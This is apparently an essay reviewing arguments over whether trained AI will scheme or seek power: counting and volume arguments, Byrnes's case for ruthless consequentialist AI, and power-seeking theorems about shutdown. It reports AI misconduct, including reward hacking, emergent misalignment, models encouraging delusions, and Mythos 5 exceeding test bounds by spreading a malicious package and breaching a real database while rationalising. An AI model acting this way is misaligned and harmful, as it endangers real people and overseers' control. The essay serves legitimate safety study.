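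Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which they wrote before the essay, contains a response. We know a lot about colleagues before they bake anything, because they have human brains, and nobody trained them over and over until they seemed friendly. Good behaviour in training also fits many different motives. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might like smooth arm movements, bright colours, approving looks or some mixture of these.

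They therefore look at unusual situations, and they list more oddities than the six failures. Pairs of models left talking to each other drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 has written terrible prose that other models call delightful. According to one user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling *Minecraft* players into a small box to protect them. Barnett and colleagues address a related point about jailbreaks, which are inputs that people craft to make an AI break its rules. They reply that a superintelligence probably won't live among people who choose its inputs to trip it up. This is a fair answer about jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover the *Minecraft* case, where nobody was trying to trick the model.

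Some of the evidence makes language models look both human-like and strange. One model told users about a holiday "with my ex wife in the early 2010s." People write sentences like that all the time, but only something very unlike a person would say it without ever having had a wife. A language model could be made almost entirely of human parts and still combine them in a way that no human mind does. If so, the whole mind could be unlike a human's even if each of its failures has a human precedent, and its strangeness wouldn't show that it will want terrible things.

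The hardest example for the optimists seems to be models encouraging delusions. Models will say, if asked, that it is harmful to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then do it hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the model may just have trouble using its knowledge in that setting. Either way, absorbing human values from text was not enough to make the model act on them.

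Yudkowsky and Soares also expect these oddities to matter more as AIs gain power. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they predict that an advanced AI will steer towards something that seems pointless to us, with our extinction as a side effect. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs with alien motives, but even he wants people to move quickly to some other arrangement if early generations of AI turn out to be like this.

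### An argument from how AIs achieve things

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) reaches a conclusion about artificial superintelligence (ASI) as pessimistic as Yudkowsky's without making any claim about most minds. He imagines an optimist who sees no reason to expect a randomly chosen mind to be a ruthless sociopath, and answers that minds "don't just appear out of nowhere". He points out that a random object is almost certainly not a sociopath either, since it is probably something like a clod of dirt. "AI" is no better as a category, because it covers everything from route-finding programs to chatbots.

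Byrnes starts his argument from what a superintelligence could do, such as building up innovative companies for years by itself or inventing new sciences. It would be astronomically unlikely to manage this by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One way an AI can gain abilities is through imitation, by learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, from pretraining. In his view, they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

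The other explanation is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work like this, and the kind of AI that worries Byrnes most would combine the two, as he thinks the human brain does. It would have a model that predicts the results of its actions, a part that judges how good those results would be, and a part that picks actions accordingly.

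Byrnes expects such an AI to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it, because the search looks for anything that satisfies the objective. Given the objective "it's good if the human is happy", the AI would make that as probable as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says that people who built such systems in the 2010s regularly saw this behavior in the ones that worked. He doesn't mind ruthlessness in programs that play chess or design chips, because there it leads at worst to winning games or saving space on the chip.

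Imitation is safer, but Byrnes thinks it can't lead to superintelligence. Humans have had much the same brain since the Pleistocene, and they invented writing, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy without examples to copy. An AI that could do the same would be worth a fortune, so he expects companies to keep working until they have one. Either language models will keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI will overtake them, which is what he expects, or someone will modify language models to use the full power of consequentialism. In both cases the resulting AI is ruthless by default.

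In the comments, Byrnes explains the limit with a thought experiment. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would produce anything like the progress of human civilisation. They would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and mistakes would pile up without some process for selecting which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this process would have to select ideas by their results. As the models trained on more of their own work, the influence of this process would gradually replace that of human text.

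This argument depends on claims about mechanisms: that only imitation and consequentialism can produce great feats, that imitation can't go far beyond human data, and that nobody will work out in time how to make a consequentialist AI care about people. It would work just as well if there were only ten possible minds. It doesn't need a measure on the space of minds or the principle of indifference, so Bertrand's chord paradox is no objection to it.

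### Objections to the argument from mechanism

Humans are an obvious difficulty, since they pursue goals over many years and most of them aren't sociopaths. Byrnes agrees and credits the social instincts that evolution gave us. He hopes programmers will find an equivalent, but says nobody knows how yet. He therefore expects consequentialism to be ruthless only if people don't invent techniques to prevent it.

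Several readers thought that language models might already contain such an equivalent. One argued that reinforcement learning on top of imitation could produce an AI that pursues results but has human-like goals, because it began by imitating humans. Another thought this was more likely than not. On this view, developers would train the model to have a good character and keep doing so as it learned. The model could also check new lessons against the values it already had, as people interpret their experiences in light of what they care about.

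Byrnes replied that people who say this rarely explain where the training data for the learning would come from. He thinks open-ended learning needs some standard of success to keep it on course, and that after enough learning the AI will ruthlessly maximise whatever the standard measures. The reader who proposed ongoing character training answered that it could remain a fixed share of training, so its influence need not shrink to nothing. For example, it could make up 5% of every round, however many rounds there are. But 5% may not be enough if the rest of the training rewards the opposite, and neither side offered a way to calculate how much would be enough.

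One reader also disputed the claim that imitation can't invent, arguing that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent things too. Byrnes replied that a model that read the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and all the common beginners' mistakes, but he didn't think it would learn how to make sense of a field that doesn't exist yet. The same reader asked whether people who forgot everything after an hour could still make discoveries by taking careful notes. Byrnes thought they couldn't, because someone who had never seen linear algebra couldn't absorb the notes and extend them within the hour.

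This claim dates from February 2026, and newer results bear on it more directly than on the rest of the argument. Discoveries by a language model wouldn't refute Byrnes if they resulted from heavy reinforcement learning, because he would count the model as a case of consequentialism. They would be a problem for him if the model remained considerate. One reader had already objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older papers that trace most of the models' abilities to pretraining may soon become less relevant.

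Other readers asked how anyone could know that there are only two mechanisms. One answer was that people have looked for decades and found no others that work. But the reader who favoured character training pointed out that people also learn from small surprises, without copying anyone or pursuing a result. If there are more than two ways to become very capable, ruling out imitation doesn't leave only the dangerous one.

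### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on existing models can test some of these ideas, at least for the region that training reaches now. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and gets code with hidden security flaws. The examples didn't mention morality or politics. The retrained model gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans.

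Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't responsible. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character secretly sabotages people, and that training it to do one thing such a character does made it more like that character in general.

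If so, the features of reachable minds don't vary independently. In the earlier model of aim and error, they tend to go right or wrong together. This helps developers who get the main thing right, because good behaviour in one area may bring good behaviour in others. But a small amount of bad data can also do damage well outside its own subject.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the finding that good behaviors correlate a minor positive update. They doubt that the models' idea of goodness is close enough to the real thing for a superintelligence to pursue safely. It may give too much weight to what sounds respectable, as when a model refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. They also say that having a concept of goodness is different from being driven by it, and that an AI that light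 training can turn from virtue to vice is more like an actor changing roles. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows that behaviors change together but not what determines which set the AI displays.

A later experiment tested actions instead of answers. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. It then gave this version and eight ordinary models an exercise they could complete only by stealing credentials and attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The reward-hacking version did so in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%, and the ordinary models never did. Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy to test willingness rather than skill.

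### What models prefer when asked

Another way to study the reachable region is to ask models what they want. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes and had models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model prefers x to y with probability

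Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. No utilities can fit a model that firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a good fit shows that the choices hang together.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models made more consistent choices and had preferences more similar to each other's. Some of those preferences were not what any developer would have asked for. GPT-4o, for instance, valued the lives of people from some countries well above those of people from others.

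The convergence suggests that current methods reach a fairly small region of possible minds. It doesn't show that all capable minds would end up there, because the models were trained on much of the same text and went through similar training afterwards. The undesired preferences show that even a small region near human writing can contain values that most people reject.

The study is also limited because it tested only stated choices. A later investigation found a large gap between a model's statements about harm and its actions.

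### What Claude did in cybersecurity tests

That investigation followed a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, and testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

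In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four earlier incidents. All involved exercises in which the instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. The worst case again involved Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's real database. It kept stating in its written reasoning that everything was simulated.

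Anthropic tested that belief by restarting the model partway through and changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide in any of the four incidents.

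This failure differs from the one in the argument about schemers, since the models were not saving their good behaviour for later. It is closer to Byrnes's worry, because a model pursued a result and treated the reasons against its methods as obstacles. Explaining away inconvenient evidence is also a very human habit, as Barnett and colleagues might say, but few people would go as far as breaking into a company to finish a practice exercise.

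Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The figure was 31% for Claude Opus 5, 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. One company trained all these models with broadly similar methods, so even the small region that present training reaches contains minds that behave very differently under pressure. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for the bias in Mythos 5.

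More reinforcement learning didn't always make matters worse. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in that stage of training and 1.7 near the end. Anthropic also found that adding exercises meant to teach good conduct reduced the bias. Together with the 38% figure for the model that learned to cheat, this suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on what is rewarded. Byrnes could reply that these models still get most of their abilities from imitation, so they are weak evidence about an AI that doesn't.

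The percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give, because an automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only after saying that the situation or the people in it were fake, which was true in the simulated version. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models so often gave invalid reasons for thinking that nobody would get hurt. A more capable AI might be better at telling tests from reality, and its good behaviour in a test would then reveal less about what it would do outside one.

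## Whether training picks solutions in proportion to their number

Belrose and Pope's best-known argument against counting schemers, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is that the same reasoning would also show that neural networks can't learn anything.

### A counting argument against learning

Suppose a network has learned to sort 1,000 pictures into cats and dogs, and we show it 100 new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label the new pictures, or about 10^30, and all of them are consistent with perfect answers on the old ones. Only one is completely right, and about one in 10^25 makes three mistakes or fewer. More than half make between 47 and 53 mistakes, which is no better than tossing a coin. If training picked labellings in proportion to their number, the network would almost certainly overfit, doing well on its training data and badly on anything new.

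Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer the sums outside the training set has about 430 million digits. About one in 10^185,000,000 of these ways gets at least half of those sums right. Yet networks trained on the 992 sums do learn to answer new ones.

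Networks can represent functions that fit the training pictures but fail on new ones. Researchers showed this by training "poisoned" networks to get the training pictures right and a second set of pictures wrong. These networks were almost perfect on the training pictures but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. The weights of the poisoned networks were usually close to those of the good ones, so there are bad solutions nearby that ordinary training doesn't find.

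The counting argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions. In practice they usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope conclude that if counting fails this badly for overfitting, we shouldn't trust it to predict whether models will scheme.

### What the failure says about schemers

Carlsmith agreed that his hazy argument would have given overfitting substantial weight, but he didn't think this was unreasonable for someone who knew nothing about how networks turn out. Suppose Bob, who lives among all those Chinese restaurants, also lives near 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses. We learn that he played golf last weekend. We would have guessed the cinema and been wrong, but Carlsmith would still give a high probability to Bob eating Chinese food.

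Bob's golf would be relevant if it revealed a taste that also affects where he eats. Carlsmith therefore asks what we can learn about the "tastes" of training from the absence of overfitting. One suggestion is that training favours networks that behave the same way on new data as on old. This may not count against schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and only its opportunities change. Another suggestion is that training favours simple solutions. That would explain why networks generalise, but it would leave open whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers.

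Belrose and Pope offer more specific evidence. They say that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning are hard to build. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to reason through several steps and change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue that it could escape.

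This is a better kind of evidence than a count of solutions because it concerns what training favours. But both points would also be evidence against abilities that models have. A model that reasons in writing can follow a long argument even if its network is shallow, and a model that finds a single wrong character in a program is responding sharply to a subtle cue.

Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, with an overfitted network that answers zero to every sum outside its training set, which sounds simpler than adding. Carlsmith replied that it isn't simple to fit the training data and then switch to a different function. A network that did this would have to store the 992 training sums, or some way to recognise them, while a network that adds needs only one rule.

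### Whether people had already fixed the problem

One commenter on the essay thought the comparison was unfair because researchers had worked hard to overcome overfitting, presumably failing at first and keeping the methods that worked. Their eventual success doesn't show that it was a mistake to expect overfitting, and nobody has yet put the same work into preventing scheming.

This is partly true, since engineers do choose designs that generalise well. However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that networks can generalise even when they fit their training data perfectly and nothing in the method explicitly penalises complicated solutions. The networks must have an inductive bias, but researchers largely discovered it, since nobody explicitly designed the learning algorithm to have it.

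Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming, which makes the comparison between them less reassuring. Researchers could test a network on data kept out of its training, see that a method had failed, and try another. A schemer would pass such a test, so trial and error could have solved overfitting and still not work for scheming.

### Counting functions and counting settings

Another reply is that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. A function here is a complete list of which output goes with which input. Training adjusts the weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same function.

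A doorbell with three switches between the button and the bell shows the difference between counting behaviours and counting settings. The bell rings only if someone presses the button while all three switches are on. The switches have eight settings, but the doorbell has only two behaviours, working and never ringing. Never ringing makes up half of the behaviours but seven eighths of the settings.

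Hubinger made this point about a program that learns some points on a straight line. Only one line passes through the points, but many functions memorise the points and do something else between them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every program is 100 bits long. Describing the line takes 20 bits and the other 80 have no effect, so 2^80 programs produce the same line. Memorising the points takes 70 bits and the other 30 determine what happens elsewhere, so 2^30 programs memorise the points. Those programs can produce up to 2^30 different functions, but the programs that produce the line outnumber them by 2^50 to one.

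Real weights vary continuously, so instead of counting settings we can measure their volume, meaning how much of the space of possible weights they fill. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the data. They prove that it generalises if a much smaller network could also explain the data. If the large network has width W and depth D, the small one has width w and depth d, and there are n training examples, then with high probability the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong is at most roughly

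w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Doubling the width of the large network gives it about four times as many weights but only doubles this limit.

The proof works because a small network fits inside a large one in an enormous number of ways. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and only ten are needed, then only the connections into those ten have to be nearly right, which is 10,000 of the million connections between one layer and the next, or 1%. The other 99% can vary freely, so simple solutions have a huge volume. The result still holds when some labels in the training data are wrong, although the limit on the error is looser.

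### Whether training resembles guessing

These theorems are about choosing solutions at random, but real networks learn by gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, the two methods give similar results because good solutions fill much more of the space than bad ones, which makes gradient descent more likely to find a good one.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea on handwritten digits. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each adjustment from a small batch of examples.) They trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using the same 10,000 images but different random starting weights. They stopped each run when the network fitted all the training images, then recorded how it labelled 100 new ones. They also estimated how often each labelling would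 occur among networks with random weights that fitted the training images.

There were 2^100 possible labellings, as with the cats and dogs, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results from both methods. The same 913 labellings made up 97.7% of the gradient descent results and 99.96% of the random ones. The random networks were slightly more accurate, with an average error rate of 1.61% compared with 1.88% for gradient descent. The two methods also agreed closely in tests with film reviews, pictures of clothes and other versions of gradient descent.

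Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks, because finding the random networks by guessing would have taken far too long. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested guessing directly with a method called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

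Later results conflicted, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares two of them. In 2024 Peleg and Hein repeated the guessing with up to 32 training examples and found that gradient descent generalised better. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used much more training data and a method from physics to estimate how common different networks are. In many tests, the typical network that fitted the data generalised at least as well as one from carefully tuned gradient descent. In one example, this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

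Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. Random guessing quickly becomes hopeless as the number of images grows. With ten possible labels, someone guessing the labels of 30 images would need about 10^30 tries to get them all right. Pakman and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that moves through the possible networks by changing a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and avoids the common combinations so that it also reaches rare ones.

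They trained three network designs, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights restricted to +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over random choice generally shrank as the number of images grew. The learning method seems to matter a great deal when there is little data, but the design of the network explains more of the result as data increases.

A random network can generalise well only if something about its design favours good functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, and found a bias towards simple functions that exactly cancels the growth in the number of complicated ones. For example, if about a thousand functions take ten bits to describe and a million take 20, each of the longer ones is about a thousand times less likely, so the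 two groups have equal weight. The data can then determine which group the solution comes from. The bias depends on the network's design and settings. Some settings of the same design produce a "chaotic" regime, in which networks have less of this bias and generalise worse.

### How much room a trained network takes up

Belrose has also helped measure these volumes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and move its weights in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small amount. They use the distances to estimate how much of the space of possible weights behaves like that network.

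For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance that random starting weights would produce its particular behaviour is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection pressure. The chance of getting any model that predicts text equally well must be higher.

They also compared a poisoned image classifier with an ordinary one. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for much of its training, until about when it began to overfit.

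Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training is equivalent to randomly choosing a network weighted by how well it fits, is probably false, because gradient descent doesn't spread its results evenly within a region of good solutions. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending up somewhere in a region is proportional to the region's volume. Their measurements can't settle this, partly because they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that a kind of solution could fill a large total volume even if each of its regions is small, as long as there are enough of them.

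### Turner's memo and the repaired argument

If training roughly follows volume, a sound counting argument would have to measure the volume of weight settings that produce schemers. The AI researcher Alex Turner said this in a March 2024 memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. Turner thinks counting functions gives practically no evidence that larger versions of ordinary language models, trained on text and then lightly on human feedback, would become schemers. The volume of schemers would be relevant, but he says anyone who could predict it could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning.

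Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy. His memo sets aside AIs that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and he still worries about people turning language models into such agents and giving them large projects. But he thinks scheming is much less likely without the counting argument, so people could rely more on experiments. How much less likely depends on the other arguments for scheming. Carlsmith pointed out that some of his don't start from a count, such as his argument about which full-reward goal is nearest during training.

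Hubinger replied that his counting arguments had always been about settings, not functions. Turner found this hard to believe, because Hubinger's talk had said there was only one Christ, even though a huge number of settings would produce one. Hubinger had also agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them. Hubinger answered that the talk was simplified, and that he reasons about simpler models of learning, such as short programs or circuits. Turner doubts that one of these models, which weights programs by their length, has much to do with neural networks.

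Byrnes argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are "two sides of the same coin". A shorter description leaves more bits free, and each way of filling those bits counts as another possibility. For example, "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "is" takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory.

We can put this together with the earlier discussion of pointers. Suppose an honest AI needs g bits to specify an acceptable goal. A schemer can have almost anything in those g bits but needs s extra bits for the machinery of scheming. If everything else is equal and training follows volume, then

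odds of a schemer = 2^(g − s).

With a 27-bit pointer and ten bits of extra machinery, schemers are favoured by about 131,000 to one. If the machinery takes 27 bits, the odds are even, and if it takes 40, honest AIs are favoured by about 8,000 to one. This version of the argument passes the test that the parody fails, because a network that memorises its data must use bits that a network with a simple rule leaves free. But nobody has measured g or s in a real network, and a small error in either greatly changes the odds.

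One reader asked why a preference for simplicity would lead to a random goal instead of the simplest one. Byrnes answered that leaving the goal to chance is itself a simple instruction, and that the simplest goal would probably be terrible too. Wentworth thought a sound version of the argument would start from compression, since one general procedure for solving problems takes less room than a separate trick for each. Belrose doubted that networks favour such procedures. Wentworth wasn't confident that current designs do, and expected most of the danger to come from future ones.

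In *counting arguments in ai safety*, the 2026 exchange about Bertrand's chords, the defender of counting also tried counting the settings of an enormous language model. The critic thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but replied that the result depends on the selection process. The sampling experiments support the critic here, because they compare networks that already fit some training data. A labelling that is one in 10^30 by count can be the most likely result.

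### A coin at the end of the level

The experiments so far are about labels, but others have studied something closer to goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin.

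More training of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was on the right in every level. Varying the coin's position does help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and the more levels they did this in, the less often the agents ignored the coin. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving it in a couple of per cent of the levels was enough to fix the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

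A count of functions would not have predicted this. Many strange rules fit the rightmost fifth, such as "go to the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise go to the wall", but the agents' inductive bias led them to the general rule, "go to the coin", as the trainers wanted. In the original training, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, and the agents learned to go to the end. The number of possible goals does not explain that result either, and in that case the inductive bias worked against the trainers.

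### From small networks to capable ones

Moving the coin works because an agent that wants to reach the end of the level then loses reward. During training, a schemer would go to the coin wherever the trainers put it. Byrnes notes that CoinRun agents are far from capable of scheming. The game shows that a little variety can remove a wrong goal that affects behaviour in training, but it can't show how often training would produce a wrong goal that has no such effect.

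The experiments with images have a similar limit. Everyone agrees which digits are odd, so it is clear what counts as generalising well. Pakman and colleagues point out that this depends on the test data as well as the training data. An honest AI and a schemer could both continue the pattern of their training perfectly until the schemer had a chance to seize power. A bias towards simple functions explains why a network doesn't answer at random in new situations, but not which of these two it would become.

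Large language models also learn differently from the networks in these tests, because their reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model instead of random weights. Belrose and Pope compare this stage to Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the rewards as the evidence. Their comparison applies when training penalizes the model for changing too much. If the comparison holds, the share of the original space that schemers fill matters less than how readily a model trained on human text would start scheming.

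Small networks may still help researchers learn to detect schemers. Scherlis and Belrose could tell a poisoned classifier from the ordinary one using only training images on which the two behaved alike, because the poisoned one had a smaller volume. They hope similar measurements will eventually reveal scheming and other hidden behaviour in larger models. The method worked because overfitting had made the poisoned classifier more complicated, so it might miss a schemer whose goal was simpler than an honest AI's.

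## What an agent with random goals would do

Even if an AI's goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, we would still need to work out how it would behave. An agent that only wanted to count grains of sand might do so without bothering anyone. The usual reason for expecting worse is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means help with such a wide range of goals that most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists staying alive, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.

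This thesis conflates two claims that the philosopher Gallow separates in *Instrumental Divergence*: that something would help most agents achieve their goals, and that most agents would pursue it. Having a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. What a random agent would pursue depends on how its goals are drawn and what choices it faces, and several writers have specified both.

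### Rearranging the scores

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, compare each goal with its own rearrangements. A later paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. A goal gives each of these three outcomes a score, and there are six ways to hand out scores of 10, 5 and 0:

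| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man does best by dying in two of the six versions and by surviving in four. Any other three different scores, such as 1,000, 3 and 2, give the same result. "Most goals favour survival" means that in every such group of versions, at least as many favour survival as favour death. This definition avoids comparing infinite sets, because each group is finite, and it works for any scores. But it gives all the versions in a group equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

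The theorems apply to an agent that always acts optimally in an environment with finitely many states. They also require one set of options to contain a copy of another, meaning that the smaller set can be relabelled to match part of the larger one. Permanent shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. If an agent cares about its average reward in the long run and could settle in at least two other states, it would avoid shutdown under most versions of its goal.

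Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by the reward an agent could get starting there, averaged over many goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states takes the better one and averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1), so the hundredth option adds very little.

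A choice that gives an agent more power in this sense is not always the better choice for most goals. Suppose one route is worth 5 under every goal, while another is worth 4 under nine goals in ten and 50 under the tenth. The second route has the higher average, at 8.6, but the first is better under nine goals in ten.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent need not act optimally, as long as we could redirect it by changing its settings. If only one of a dial's six positions sends Pac-Man into the ghost, the other five keep him alive, however the dial controls his movements. But if a program runs into the ghost at every setting, the theorem doesn't apply. They suspect that better training methods are easier to redirect. An early method called DQN never got out of the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward in another room could have changed what it learned.

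The same game shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on what the goals are about. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down a ladder. If goals score final outcomes, going down is best for most of them, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If goals score the first move, going down is best for only a fifth of them, and the player dies under the other four fifths.

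### How many outcomes shutdown counts as

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting argument by applying it to an invented place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. An agent can move freely around this network but can never leave it, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that most versions of any goal favour entering Dreamland or are indifferent.

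In the Pac-Man example, dividing death into 98 different endings would make death the best choice in 98% of versions. If this is a good guide to what AIs would do, designers could easily make them harmless by dividing a harmless outcome, such as counting sheep, into many states. If it isn't a good guide, because a sensible agent would treat those states as much the same, then we also can't learn much from shutdown usually being listed as one state.

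Thorstad has more sympathy for the second answer, which seems right. But it applies to the outcomes of survival too. If an agent didn't care which fruit it got, only two outcomes would matter to it, death and fruit, and the share of versions that favoured survival would fall from two thirds to a half. The share depends on how much the outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about. The outcomes open to a working AI probably differ more than those in Dreamland, but we can't establish that by listing states, because it depends on the world and on the AI's goals.

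### Gallow's random desires

Gallow draws goals in a different way. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who gives a score to every world, meaning every way that things could turn out. He assumes that there are finitely many worlds, and that we know so little about Sia's desires that:

- we expect the same average score for every world;
- a score any given amount above that average is as likely as one the same amount below it;
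- learning the scores of some worlds tells us nothing about the scores of others.

Sia maximises expected utility. If she makes a single choice between two acts with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. This is because every goal has an equally likely opposite, in which all the scores are flipped around the average so that the best world becomes the worst. An agent with the flipped goal ranks the two acts the other way round. So if Sia could only leave humanity alone or destroy it, she would have no bias towards destruction, but there would still be a terrible 50% chance that she would choose it.

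With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. For this result Gallow also assumes that every world's score follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to world W, Sia's expected utility for that act has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(W)²).

The standard deviation of an act's expected score is σ if the act leads to one world for certain, and half that if it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, because high and low scores tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If one act is certain and two others each lead to four equally likely worlds, Sia chooses the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's illustration, the figures are 38%, 33% and 29%.

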